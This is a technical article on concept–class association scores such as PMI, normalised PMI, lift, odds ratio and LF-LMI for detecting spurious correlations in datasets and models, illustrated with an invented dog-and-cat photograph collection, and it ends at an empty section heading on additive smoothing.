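# Measuring how strongly a concept is associated with a class: baselines, statistical pitfalls and debiasing

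## Concepts, classes and what an association score counts

A concept–class association score measures how strongly a property of an input, such as grass in a photograph, goes together with the label that a machine-learning model has to predict, such as dog. Researchers compute these scores to find out whether a training set, or a model trained on it, ties a label to something that has little to do with it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a common example, a model that has to tell cows from camels. Photographs mostly show cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so a model can do well by using the colour of the ground, but it then tends to mistake a cow against a yellow background for a camel. They also describe a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It had learned to find the metal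 token that technicians place on the patient, because the token's position varied between hospitals and so gave a clue to how common the disease was at each one.

A model can score well on test images from the same source while relying on a concept that often appears with a class. Searching through the model's errors does not always reveal this reliance. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) notes that if the training set mostly shows birds over the ocean and the test set shows birds nowhere else, there are no errors that would expose it. An association score measures the link between the concept and the class directly.

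### What belongs to a dog and what does not

A class is one of the labels a classifier chooses between. A concept is a property that people can name and that an input has or lacks, such as grass, a watermark, a smile or, in text, slang. In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed photographs from the training data of a cat and dog classifier so that grass appeared mainly with dogs and cages mainly with cats. A classifier that has learned to identify dogs by grass will label a cat on a lawn as a dog.

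A core concept is part of what makes an input belong to a class. A muzzle is a core concept for dog, even when the dog is facing away from the camera. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a class and a concept that is not core to it, such as the link between dog and grass. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) makes a similar distinction between features that are always part of an object's definition and features that only tend to appear with it, such as fingers in pictures of a band aid. In that study, crowd workers reviewed 1,160 visual features that mattered for predicting 232 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and judged 160 of them to be spurious.

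Choi and Lim try to replace the human judge with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. They blank out the region of a picture where a concept appears and measure how far CLIP's confidence in the class name falls. Then they keep only that region and measure how much confidence remains. They count concepts that score high on the two tests combined as essential to the class, and the rest as context. CLIP's own associations can distort these scores. If it already connects beaches with turtles, blanking out the beach will lower its confidence, and sand will look more essential to a turtle than it is.

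The word "spurious" has a stricter meaning in statistics, where it covers any correlation that is not causal and arises by chance or from a third variable. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Their correlation is spurious in this sense but stable enough to be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers on the subject and found very few that used a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a human would rely on, or did social harm. A correlation can be objectionable for one of these reasons but not another. For example, a link between grass and dogs might hold in all new photographs and still be irrelevant to recognising a dog.

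Another usage of "spurious" includes the model in the definition. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a feature spurious once the classifier has learned it as a feature of the class, and harmful if it alone triggers the prediction when no object of that class is in the picture. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) use the same two steps in *Spawrious*, a set of generated pictures of dog breeds against various backgrounds. The wider sense, which leaves the model out, is more convenient for measurement because counting is enough to establish a link between grass and dog, whereas measuring reliance, the degree to which changing the concept changes the prediction, requires an experiment on the model.

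*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes these links mostly to how people put datasets together. Some combinations of class and concept get far more examples than others, and a small sample can show a pattern by chance that a larger one would not.

### Labels, predictions, activations

An association between grass and dog can appear in a dataset's labels, in a model's predictions, or in the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers its layers compute to make a prediction.

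Counting how often a concept occurs with a class in a dataset requires no trained classifier. Choi and Lim report that about 75% of the ImageNet pictures labelled leatherback sea turtle show a beach and only 15% an underwater scene. Counting also works for text. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examines a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and finds that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs.

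When the association is measured in a model's predictions, the model's output replaces the labels. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) treated everything an image classifier recognised in a picture as an unordered bag of words, and counted how often "bike" appeared with "man" and how often with "woman". This method doesn't need human labels. However, a classifier that made no mistakes would still reproduce any association in the pictures, so a strong association in the predictions does not by itself show that the model has added to it.

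Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, come closer to isolating the model's own contribution. They have a model rank a set of pictures by how well each fits a query, then compare the top of the ranking with the whole set. With the query "person", smiling faces were 12.3 percentage points more frequent at the top of one model's ranking than in the full set of face photographs. In a second set of faces, the difference was 6.0 points. Across the models they tested, 14 of 15 such shifts had the same direction in both sets, which is decent evidence that the shifts came from the models rather than from one peculiar dataset.

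Researchers compare directions inside the model because there is nothing there to count. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) takes pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and random pictures, and finds the flat boundary that best separates the activations of the two sets. It uses the direction perpendicular to that boundary to represent "striped". Ahn and colleagues average the activations of image fragments that show the concept, then measure how closely the activations of a whole photograph align with the direction of that average.

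### The two-by-two table

One invented dataset of 10,000 photographs, 5,000 of dogs and 5,000 of cats, is enough for the arithmetic. Fur is visible in 9,000 photographs, of which 4,500 show dogs. Grass appears in 2,000, of which 1,600 show dogs, and a frisbee appears in 4, all with dogs. There are 4,000 outdoor photographs, of which 3,200 show dogs, and they include every photograph with grass.

For any one concept and class, sorting the photographs by whether they have the concept and whether they belong to the class gives four counts. For grass and dog they are these:

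| | Dog | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| No grass | 3,400 | 4,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Dividing the totals by 10,000 gives P(grass) = 0.2 and P(dog) = 0.5, and dividing the top left cell gives the joint probability P(grass, dog) = 0.16. If grass and dogs were independent, the joint probability would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The scores called lift and pointwise mutual information compare the observed joint probability with this expected value.

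Dividing the same cell by its row total gives P(dog | grass) = 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.8, the share of grass photographs that show a dog. Dividing it by its column total gives P(grass | dog) = 1,600 / 5,000 = 0.32, the share of dog photographs that show grass. Ravuru and Srivastava call the first share precision and the second coverage. People easily confuse the two, which differ widely in this example.

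Ye and colleagues call each of the four cells a group. The problem with relying on grass would show in the smallest group, the 400 cats on grass. A classifier that used only grass, answering "dog" when it is present and "cat" when it is absent, would be right on 1,600 + 4,600 = 6,200 photographs, or 62%, but wrong on all 400 of those cats.

No calculation from the table can distinguish a core concept from a spurious one, so a person has to decide which concepts define the class. Ravuru and Srivastava define a spurious correlation as any case where P(class | concept) differs from P(class). Grass meets this definition, since P(dog | grass) is 0.8 and P(dog) is 0.5, but a visible dog muzzle would also meet it, and by a wider margin. They encountered this problem with film reviews, where words of praise and blame passed all their statistical filters. These words correlate with the label because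 they are what the task measures.

### Filling in the cells

The table also requires deciding, for each photograph, whether the concept is present. Human annotators can do this, but it is slow and expensive on a large collection. A captioning model can describe each picture in a sentence, from which a second program extracts the things mentioned, as Parent and colleagues do. A vision-language model such as CLIP can directly score how well the picture matches the word "grass". Another option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at a time. Many of the features match a recognisable concept. Choi and Lim use this method for images, and Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use it for text in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*.

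None of the automatic methods is very accurate. The F1 score combines missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Choi and Lim's autoencoder features averaged 0.72 over six annotated image collections, while two captioning models averaged 0.58 and 0.43. The gap probably overstates the autoencoder's advantage a little, because Choi and Lim used labelled training examples to pick the best feature and threshold for each concept, and the captioning methods did not use such examples.

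Parent and colleagues work out what an imperfect detector does to the result. Suppose it finds grass in a fraction α of the pictures that have grass, and wrongly reports it in a fraction β of those that do not. Then

observed share = β + (α − β) × true share.

Subtracting the observed share in the whole collection from the observed share in part of it cancels the constant term β, so the observed difference is the true difference times (α − β). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, grass would appear to be in 32.4% of the dog photographs and 24% of all photographs, a difference of 8.4 points when the true difference is 12. The association shrinks but keeps its direction as long as α is larger than β.

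The derivation lets error rates vary between concepts but assumes that each concept's error rates are the same in both sets of pictures, which may not be true. In the invented collection, 90% of cats and 90% of dogs have fur. If a captioning model mentioned fur for 90% of the furry cats but only 60% of the furry dogs, fur would appear in the captions for 81% of cats and 54% of dogs, and the model's errors alone would have created the association.

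Missing labels cause similar problems. *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces* (2022) gives the example of a picture of a car with no "butterfly" label. The missing label may mean that there is no butterfly or that nobody checked, and a two-by-two table puts both cases in the "absent" row.

### Which concept goes most with dog?

Even with every cell correct, the obvious question about the invented collection has no obvious answer.

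| Concept | Photographs with it | Dogs among them | Share of dogs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fur | 9,000 | 4,500 | 50% |
| Outdoors | 4,000 | 3,200 | 80% |
| Grass | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% |
| Frisbee | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Fur ranks first and the frisbee last when concepts are ranked by the number of dog photographs they appear in. The two swap places when concepts are ranked by the share of their photographs that show dogs. Ranking by coverage gives the same order as ranking by count, because coverage divides every count by the same 5,000 dog photographs.

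Neither winner is satisfying. Fur also appears on 4,500 cats, so knowing that a photograph shows fur doesn't help identify the animal. The frisbee's perfect score rests on four pictures, and a single cat with a frisbee would lower it to 80%, level with grass. Both won on raw association scores, which don't compare the observed figure with anything else.

In real data too, the choice of association measure can change which labels rank as most skewed. Aka and colleagues ranked the nearly 20,000 labels in Open Images by how much more strongly each was associated with "man" than with "woman", and repeated the ranking with several measures. Some measures gave more weight to common labels and others to rare ones. The top 100 labels under a variant of pointwise mutual information and the top 100 under the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, an overlap measure, had only 7 labels in common.

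Grass and outdoors are both at 80% in the table. Because all the grass is outdoors, neither figure shows whether grass itself is linked to dogs or whether the dogs in this collection were outside more often than the cats.

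## Co-occurrence scores, raw and corrected for frequency

All co-occurrence scores are computed from the same four counts in the two-by-two table, but they rank concepts differently because they divide those counts by different quantities. The table below shows nine scores for the link between dog and three concepts in the invented collection. PMI is pointwise mutual information, nPMI is its normalised version, and ln is the natural logarithm.

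| Score | Calculation | Fur | Grass | Frisbee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint count | photographs with both the concept and a dog | 4,500 | 1,600 | 4 |
| P(concept given dog) | joint count / dog photographs | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.0008 |
| P(dog given concept) | joint count / photographs with the concept | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Difference between classes | P(concept given dog) − P(concept given cat) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.0008 |
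| Ratio between classes | P(concept given dog) / P(concept given cat) | 1 | 4 | infinite |
| Lift | P(concept, dog) / (P(concept) × P(dog)) | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| PMI | ln(lift) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| nPMI | PMI / −ln P(concept, dog) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Odds ratio | odds of dog with the concept / odds of dog without it | 1 | 5.4 | infinite |

Fur ranks first under two of the nine scores and the frisbee under five. Grass ranks first only under nPMI and the difference between classes.

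### Shares and gaps between classes

The joint count grows with the size of the dataset, so it can only compare concepts within one class of one dataset. P(concept | dog) removes the effect of class size, but it is still higher for concepts that are common across the whole dataset, as the score for fur shows.

P(dog | concept) has the opposite weakness. It depends on how common dogs are in the collection, not on how common the concept is. Suppose someone added 45,000 cats, with the same share on grass as the existing cats. There would now be 4,000 cats on grass, and P(dog | grass) would fall from 0.80 to 1,600 / 5,600 = 0.29, even though a dog would still be four times as likely as a cat to be on grass.

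Comparing P(concept | class) between two classes deals with both problems. The difference for grass is 0.32 − 0.08 = 0.24, and for fur it is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. Fairness researchers call this difference the demographic parity gap when the two classes are groups of people. The difference can't be larger than the concept's share in the class where it is more common, so a rare concept always gets a small difference. The frisbee could not have a difference above 0.0008, however it was distributed among the dogs and cats.

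The ratio has no such limit. Grass appears in 32% of dog photographs and 8% of cat photographs, and outdoor scenes appear in 64% and 16%. Both have a ratio of 4, but the difference is 24 percentage points for grass and 48 for outdoor scenes. The ratio is therefore better for finding concepts that are much more common in one class, and the difference is better for finding those that also appear in many pictures. A drawback of the ratio is that it becomes infinite when a concept never occurs in the comparison class, as with frisbees, which appear in none of the collection's cat photographs.

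### Lift and its ceiling

For grass and dog, lift is 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6, so the two occur together 1.6 times as often as they would by chance. The same number comes from P(dog | grass) / P(dog) = 0.8 / 0.5 and from P(grass | dog) / P(grass) = 0.32 / 0.2. Lift is symmetric, so it cannot show whether grass predicts dogs better than dogs predict grass.

P(dog | concept) cannot exceed 1, so lift cannot exceed 1 / P(dog), which is 2 here. The frisbee reaches this maximum with four photographs. For a class with only 100 of the 10,000 photographs, such as one rare breed, the maximum is 100. If 3% of the photographs with some concept showed that breed, the lift would be 3, higher than any concept can score with dog, even though the other 97% would show some other animal. Lifts are therefore not comparable between classes of different sizes.

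Lift also cannot exceed 1 / P(concept). Fur appears in 90% of the photographs, so its lift for a class can be at most 1.11, even if every photograph in that class shows fur. A lift of 1.1 is therefore close to the maximum for fur, but it indicates only a weak association for grass.

### Pointwise mutual information

PMI is the logarithm of lift:

PMI(concept, class) = ln [P(concept, class) / (P(concept) × P(class))].

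Taking the logarithm puts "no association" at 0 and makes the scale symmetric. A pair that occurs twice as often as expected by chance gets 0.69, and a pair that occurs half as often as expected gets −0.69. The logarithm doesn't change the order of the concepts, so the frisbee still ranks above grass. The scores also still have ceilings, which are now the logarithms of the original ones.

Church and Hanks (1990) introduced the score to the study of language in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, taking the formula from the information theorist Robert Fano. Psychologists had measured word associations by asking a few thousand people which word came to mind after each of 200 others. To get such associations from text alone, Church and Hanks counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words.

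In 15 million words from the Associated Press, counted with a five-word window, "doctors" was followed by "nurses" 30 times, and "a" was followed by "doctors" 41 times. By raw count, "doctors" is more strongly associated with "a" than with "nurses". But "a" occurred 284,690 times in the corpus and "nurses" only 241 times. Church and Hanks used PMI with base-2 logarithms, which corrects for these frequencies, and the scores were 10.7 for "doctors" and "nurses" and 0.95 for "a" and "doctors". The window pairs each word with the four words after it, which adds 2 to every score, so "a" and "doctors" occurred together less often than expected by chance.

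The same article shows that PMI tends to give rare things higher scores. In counts from 4.1 million subject-verb-object combinations, "martinis" scored 12.6 as something to drink after 3 occurrences, "beer" 9.9 after 29 and "water" 7.2 after 43. PMI is unstable when counts are small, so Church and Hanks ignored every pair seen five times or fewer in their counts of neighbouring words, a cut-off they called arbitrary. The same cut-off would remove the frisbee but keep a concept with six photographs.

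### Normalised PMI

Gerlof Bouma proposed the normalised version in 2009 for finding fixed word combinations. *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces* gives it as

nPMI(concept, class) = PMI(concept, class) / −ln P(concept, class).

The divisor is the highest PMI possible for a pair that occurs together this often. Neither the concept nor the class can be rarer than their combination, so lift is at most 1 / P(concept, class). For grass and dog, the maximum PMI is −ln 0.16 = 1.83, which gives an nPMI of 0.47 / 1.83 = 0.26. For the frisbee, the maximum is −ln 0.0004 = 7.82 and the nPMI is 0.69 / 7.82 = 0.09, so grass now ranks above the frisbee. Outdoor scenes have the same lift as grass but are twice as common, so their nPMI is higher still, at 0.41.

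An nPMI of 0 means the pair occurs together as often as chance predicts, −1 means the two never occur together, and 1 means neither appears without the other. The frisbee never appears without a dog, but 4,996 dogs appear without a frisbee, which keeps the frisbee's score low.

This correction works only because dogs are common. If a red leash appeared in the same four photographs as the frisbee and nowhere else, leash and frisbee would have an nPMI of 1, the maximum, based on just four photographs. So nPMI lowers the scores of rare concepts when the class makes up half the data, but often doesn't when there are thousands of mostly rare labels.

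Role and Nadif (2011), in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, found that nPMI only slightly reduced PMI's bias towards rare word pairs in text. They took 70,922 word pairs from about a million French Wikipedia articles, left out words that occurred in fewer than 100 documents, and ranked the pairs by several scores. The PMI and nPMI rankings lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other. In one example, the French words for "song" and "single" occurred together about nine times as often as "basidiomycota" (a division of fungi) and "champignon" (mushroom), but the fungal pair had a higher nPMI (0.92 compared with 0.91).

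A stronger correction raises the joint probability to a higher power before taking the logarithm. Squared PMI is

PMI²(concept, class) = ln [P(concept, class)² / (P(concept) × P(class))],

which is the same as the logarithm of P(class | concept) × P(concept | class). It put the musical pair ahead. For the invented photographs, however, the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for fur and 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256 for grass, so squared PMI ranks fur above grass even though fur has no association with dogs at all. It has no fixed value for "no association", because an independent pair scores the logarithm of its joint probability, whatever that happens to be.

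Cubing the joint probability favours common pairs even more. Role and Nadif list the words most associated with "football" in Wikipedia titles and categories. PMI ranked "midfielder", "midfielders" and "cornerbacks" highest, while the cubed version ranked "league", "clubs" and "england" highest. Which list is better depends on whether the person searching wants specialist vocabulary or the general topic.

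### The odds ratio

The odds of dog to cat are 1,600 to 400, or 4, with grass and 3,400 to 4,600, or 0.74, without it, so the odds ratio is 4 / 0.74 = 5.4. Unlike lift, the odds ratio does not depend on how many dogs or cats the collection contains. Adding the 45,000 cats would raise the lift of grass for dog from 1.6 to 3.1 and nPMI from 0.26 to 0.32. The odds ratio would remain 5.4, because the numbers of cats with and without grass would both rise tenfold. It is therefore a good choice for comparing datasets with different proportions of each class.

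People often misread the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Dogs make up 80% of the photographs with grass and 42.5% of those without, so a photograph with grass is 1.9 times as likely to show a dog, although the odds ratio is 5.4. The odds ratio also becomes infinite when either count in its denominator is zero, as happens for the frisbee.

### What to compare with

The choice of baseline affects the result as much as the choice of formula. Lift uses chance as its baseline, but it also equals P(grass | dog) / P(grass), which compares the dogs with the whole collection and gives 1.6. Half of that collection is dogs, which pulls the baseline towards the rate for dogs. Comparing the dogs with only the remaining photographs, the cats, gives a ratio of 4.

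For differences, the relation between the two baselines is exact:

P(concept | class) − P(concept) = (1 − P(class)) × [P(concept | class) − P(concept | other classes)].

For grass, the difference from the whole collection is 12 percentage points, half the 24-point difference from the cats. If a class makes up one photograph in a thousand, the first difference is 0.999 times the second, so the choice between these two baselines hardly matters.

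With three or more classes, a class can be compared with all the others together or with a single rival. Suppose that the invented collection gained 5,000 photographs of fish, none with grass. The lift of grass for dog would rise from 1.6 to 2.4, and the ratio between dogs and all other animals would rise from 4 to 8. The ratio between dogs and cats would stay at 4. This last ratio is the better one for checking whether a classifier might mistake cats on lawns for dogs, because adding fish makes grass look more distinctive of dogs without making that mistake more likely.

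Jiang and colleagues use the strictest form of comparison. To find differences between collections of text, their toolkit takes the share of documents in one collection that contain a feature and subtracts the highest share in any other collection. When they compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other language models, an open offer of further help was 46.3 percentage points more common in Grok-4's answers than in those of GPT-5, which had the next-highest share. Subtracting the average of the nine models would have given a larger gap, but it could also have made a feature look distinctive when another model's answers contained it just as often.

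Independence itself may also be a poor baseline, because grammar makes some word combinations more likely than chance even when the particular words have no special association. A year after proposing nPMI, Bouma replaced the independence assumption with expected probabilities from a statistical model trained on the text. He tested the new scores against three reference lists of word combinations and found that their effectiveness varied. For grass and dogs, a similar change would be to compare how often grass appears in dog photographs with how often it appears in other outdoor photographs.

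### Ten scores on the same pictures

Aka and colleagues show what these choices do to a large set of real labels. Their ranking of the machine-generated labels in Open Images, a public collection of millions of pictures, uses a difference that they call the association gap. With "man" and "woman" as the classes and "bike" as the concept, it is

gap(bike) = A(woman, bike) − A(man, bike),

where A can be any score. They tried ten: demographic parity, PMI, squared PMI, two versions of nPMI, a score that they call the log-likelihood ratio or LLR, the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, the Jaccard index, Kendall's rank correlation and a t-test score. The Jaccard index is an overlap measure, like Sørensen–Dice. One version of nPMI divides by the logarithm of the joint probability, as above, and the other by the logarithm of the label's own probability.

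They then took the 100 labels with the largest gaps under each score and looked at how many pictures had each label.

| Score | Rarest label in the top 100 | Most common label in the top 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI, squared PMI and LLR | 15 | 10,551 | 1,021 |
| nPMI, joint probability | 34 | 270,748 | 13,869 |
| nPMI, label probability | 35 | 562,445 | 23,156 |
| t-test | 960 | 562,445 | – |
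| Sørensen–Dice | 2,906 | 562,445 | 67,648 |
| Jaccard | 4,158 | 562,445 | 70,403 |
| Kendall | 6,104 | 785,045 | 134,077 |
| Demographic parity | 6,104 | 785,045 | 154,961 |

The frequency ranges of the top-ranked labels under PMI and demographic parity barely overlap. A demographic parity gap cannot be larger than the label's share among men or among women, whichever is larger, so no rare label can reach the top. The labels that leaned most towards women under demographic parity included "Happiness", "Smile" and "Fashion", each on more than 100,000 pictures. Under PMI, they included "Dido Flip" (a hairstyle), "Treggings" and "Lace Wig", each on fewer than 200.

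PMI, squared PMI and LLR share a row because their gaps put the labels in the same order. Aka and colleagues report this as an experimental result: the three scores had the same top 100, and more than 99% of label pairs kept their relative order. It also follows from the formulas. For a label y, write

R(y) = ln [P(man, y) / P(woman, y)] and k = ln [P(woman) / P(man)].

The gaps between man and woman are then

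- LLR gap = ln P(man | y) − ln P(woman | y) = R(y)
- PMI gap = ln P(y | man) − ln P(y | woman) = R(y) + k
- squared PMI gap = 2R(y) + k

The label's own probability P(y) cancels in all three scores, and k is the same for every label. Adding the same constant to every score or doubling every score doesn't change their order, so the three rankings must be identical. The few pairs that changed places probably reflect ties or rounding. The ten scores therefore give at most eight different rankings, and the agreement between these three is not evidence that any of them is right. Squared PMI favours common pairs when it scores one class, but this correction disappears when one class's score is subtracted from another's.

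The name LLR is also confusing. This score is only the logarithm of a ratio of two counts, but in statistics a log-likelihood ratio usually means a test statistic that uses all four cells of the table and grows with the amount of data.

A smaller problem is that both nPMI formulas in the appendix lack the usual minus sign in the denominator. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the formulas as printed would reverse the sign of every score. The mistake is probably in the printed formulas and not in the calculation. The published rankings fit the usual definition, with labels such as "Eye Liner" and "Long Hair" leaning towards women, and *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces*, by several of the same researchers, includes the minus sign.

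### How good is the case for nPMI?

Aka and colleagues conclude that nPMI is the most useful score for this task because its top 100 includes both rare and common labels. They argue that a good measure should detect a gender skew in "Nissan Maxima" as well as in "car", even though far fewer pictures have the more specific label. They also argue that common labels deserve auditing even when their skew is moderate, because they affect more pictures.

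These are sensible preferences, but the experiment doesn't test whether the labels that nPMI finds are more biased than the others. Nobody had marked in advance which labels carried a problematic association, so there was no way to count how many each score found. A top 100 that spans many frequencies would be an advantage if real biases also spanned many frequencies, but if most of them were in common labels, demographic parity would do better. Aka and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with fully annotated data and the question of whether nPMI suits tasks with few labels, such as loan applications.

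They ran one controlled test of how the scores respond to frequency. They added an artificial label to the real ones, then varied its count while keeping the ratio between its co-occurrences with men and with women constant. Its rank under each formula changed roughly as the formula's derivatives predicted. This confirms that the formulas behave on real data as they do in theory, but it doesn't show that any particular response to frequency is right.

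nPMI's lists are much closer to PMI's than to those of demographic parity. Among the 15 labels that leaned most towards women under nPMI, only "Long Hair" was on more than 11,000 pictures. Seven of the labels named in that list were also in PMI's top 15, but only "Long Hair" was also in demographic parity's. (The counts for "Boho-chic", "Webcam Model" and "Bohemian Style" differ between the lists, apparently by mistake, but all three labels are rare in both.) The most common label in nPMI's top 100 was on 270,748 pictures, exactly the count that the appendix gives for "Woman", so it is probably a label for gender itself and not a stereotype.

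The invented photographs suggest why rare labels can still rank high. The frisbee has an nPMI of 0.09 with dog, but no cat photograph contains one, so its nPMI with cat is −1 and the gap is 1.09. The gap for grass is 0.54. Normalising ranked the frisbee below grass when dog was the only class, but subtracting the score for cat moves it back above grass. If one cat photograph with a frisbee were added, the frisbee's gap would drop to 0.16. In Open Images, nPMI's top 100 included at least one label that occurred with "man" only once.

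Aka and colleagues considered sorting the labels into frequency bands and ranking them within each band. They rejected this because someone would have to set a separate threshold for every band, and they preferred to build the adjustment into the score. That saves work, but the nPMI formula fixes how much rarity counts relative to skew, and a user who disagrees with that weighting can't change it, whereas bands would at least make the choice visible. For an audit of a model with thousands of labels, it seems safer to rank by both demographic parity and nPMI and read both lists, since they overlap so little.

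### Weighting by the logarithm of the count

Another way to keep rare concepts from ranking too high is to multiply PMI by a measure of frequency. Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies it by the joint count. A pair with no association still scores 0, however common it is, so LMI avoids squared PMI's error with fur. But the joint count can be so large that a pair with a very weak association gets the highest score.

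Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, encountered this with SNLI, which has about 550,000 training sentence pairs, each given one of three labels, including contradiction. He looked for two-word phrases in the second sentence that predicted the label. For contradiction, the phrase with the highest LMI was "in the". It occurred 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions, compared with the 33% expected if labels were balanced.

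His remedy was to replace the count with its logarithm:

LF-LMI(phrase, label) = ln(count of phrase with label) × ln [P(label | phrase) / P(label)].

The second factor is PMI. With this score, "nobody is" came first. It occurred 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. The top 15 contained five negation phrases, compared with one under ordinary LMI, and no longer included "in the", "on the" and "in a". Earlier researchers had found that people who write contradictions for these datasets tend to negate the first sentence, which gave some independent reason to expect negation at the top. Six phrases appeared in both lists, among them "is sleeping" and "a cat". Román Jaimes says that each of his 15 phrases predicts a contradiction with a probability above 0.85, but his own table gives 0.83 for "swimming in".

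In the invented collection, LF-LMI is 3.5 for grass, 1.0 for the frisbee and 0 for fur, which is a reasonable order. Unlike nPMI, LF-LMI depends on the size of the dataset, because it uses a count rather than a proportion. Copying every photograph would leave all the associations unchanged but would raise the LF-LMI of both grass and the frisbee. As a dataset grows with its proportions fixed, the logarithms of the counts become more alike, and the ranking drifts towards that of plain PMI. An LF-LMI threshold chosen on one dataset therefore cannot be used on another of a different size.

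### nPMI for pairs of text features

Jiang and colleagues had no fixed class to compare the concepts with, which made their search harder. Their toolkit passes each document through a language model and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, records which features are active, and scores every pair of features by nPMI. Many high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues keep only those whose two features have very different written descriptions.

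They also considered an alternative, conditional occurrence, which is the larger of P(i | j) and P(j | i) for features i and j. It is easier to interpret, and it can detect one-way links, such as a topic that nearly always comes with offensive language even though most offensive language is about something else. But it doesn't correct for how common each feature is, so a feature present in 90% of documents will score about 0.9 with almost anything. In the invented collection, conditional occurrence would be 0.9 for fur and dog, 0.8 for grass and dog, and 1 for the frisbee and dog, so grass would come last.

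Of a million pairs sampled from 5,000 documents, far more had a high conditional occurrence than a high nPMI. Jiang and colleagues chose nPMI mainly because so many high scores made it difficult to find a threshold for conditional occurrence that separated a manageable group of pairs from the rest.

Unlike Aka and colleagues, they tested their method on associations they had planted. They mixed 10 generated texts into 990 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The generated texts combined Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, or conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The toolkit recovered the planted pairs. A language model that read the documents directly and listed correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the documents were reordered. In a larger test with 10,000 texts, it found the link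 between baseball and slang in all ten batches when 1% of the texts were planted, but in none when 0.2% were.

This is better evidence for nPMI than a list that covers many frequencies. However, it tests the whole toolkit and does not show how many planted pairs PMI or conditional occurrence would have recovered. The choice of planted pairs may also have favored nPMI. If Croatian and emojis are both rare in the surrounding documents and appear together in the planted ones, they resemble the leash and the frisbee, which have an nPMI of 1 based on four photographs.

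For real data, Jiang and colleagues had a language model recheck whether each feature was present and recomputed nPMI from those judgements. The toolkit's pairs generally kept higher scores than pairs proposed by a language model or drawn from a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that occur together. In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, question-and-answer features co-occurred with software features, and the documents that produced this association were Stack Exchange-style discussions. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied a large part of the collection.

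## Rare concepts, chance and the testing of many pairs

A baseline corrects a score for how common the concept and the class are, but not for sampling error, the difference between the association in a collection of photographs and in the wider population it came from. The frisbee has a lift of 2 because all four photographs containing one show dogs, where chance predicts two. But if a concept unrelated to either animal appeared in four photographs, all four would show dogs one time in sixteen, and all four would show cats just as often.

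An audit of thousands of concepts will find many such chance associations. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of dog and cat photographs, with labels for 20,000 concepts. Each concept appears in four photographs and has no real link to either animal. It has a 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8 chance of appearing in only one class, so about 2,500 concepts will do so. Half of these will have a PMI of 0.69 with dog, the highest value possible, and half will have the same PMI with cat. A real association with dog, such as grass at 0.47, would rank below more than a thousand chance associations.

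### Minimum counts

The simplest remedy is to ignore rare concepts. The probability that an unassociated concept with n occurrences appears in only one class is 2^(1−n), which falls quickly as n grows.

| Occurrences of each concept | Chance of appearing in one class only | Expected number among 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 1 in 32 | 625 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 39 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.04 |

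A frequency cut-off removes the worst cases, but the concepts just above it are still the most likely to have extreme scores. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), a study of how to find the words that distinguish political groups, gives an example from a popular economics book that lists the baby names that best signal highly educated parents. The list includes only names that occur at least 10 times. It starts with Lucienne for girls and Dov for boys, and Monroe and colleagues suspect that the names on it occurred barely more than 10 times each.

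Whether a count is too small also depends on how common the other item in the pair is. In *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, Moore (2004) examined 500,000 English sentences from the Canadian parliament and their French translations. If an English word and a French word each occur once, the chance that they fall in the same sentence pair is 1 in 500,000. There were 391 million combinations of such words, so chance should have produced about 782 matches. Moore found 19,312, so chance explains only about 4% of them. Requiring a count of at least two would have discarded thousands of real translations.

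For the same reason, chance cannot explain why the red leash appeared in the same four photographs as the frisbee. Two unrelated concepts with four photographs each would appear in exactly the same ones about once in 400 trillion times. But dogs appear in half the collection, so a rare concept can easily appear only in photographs of dogs by chance.

### Additive smoothing

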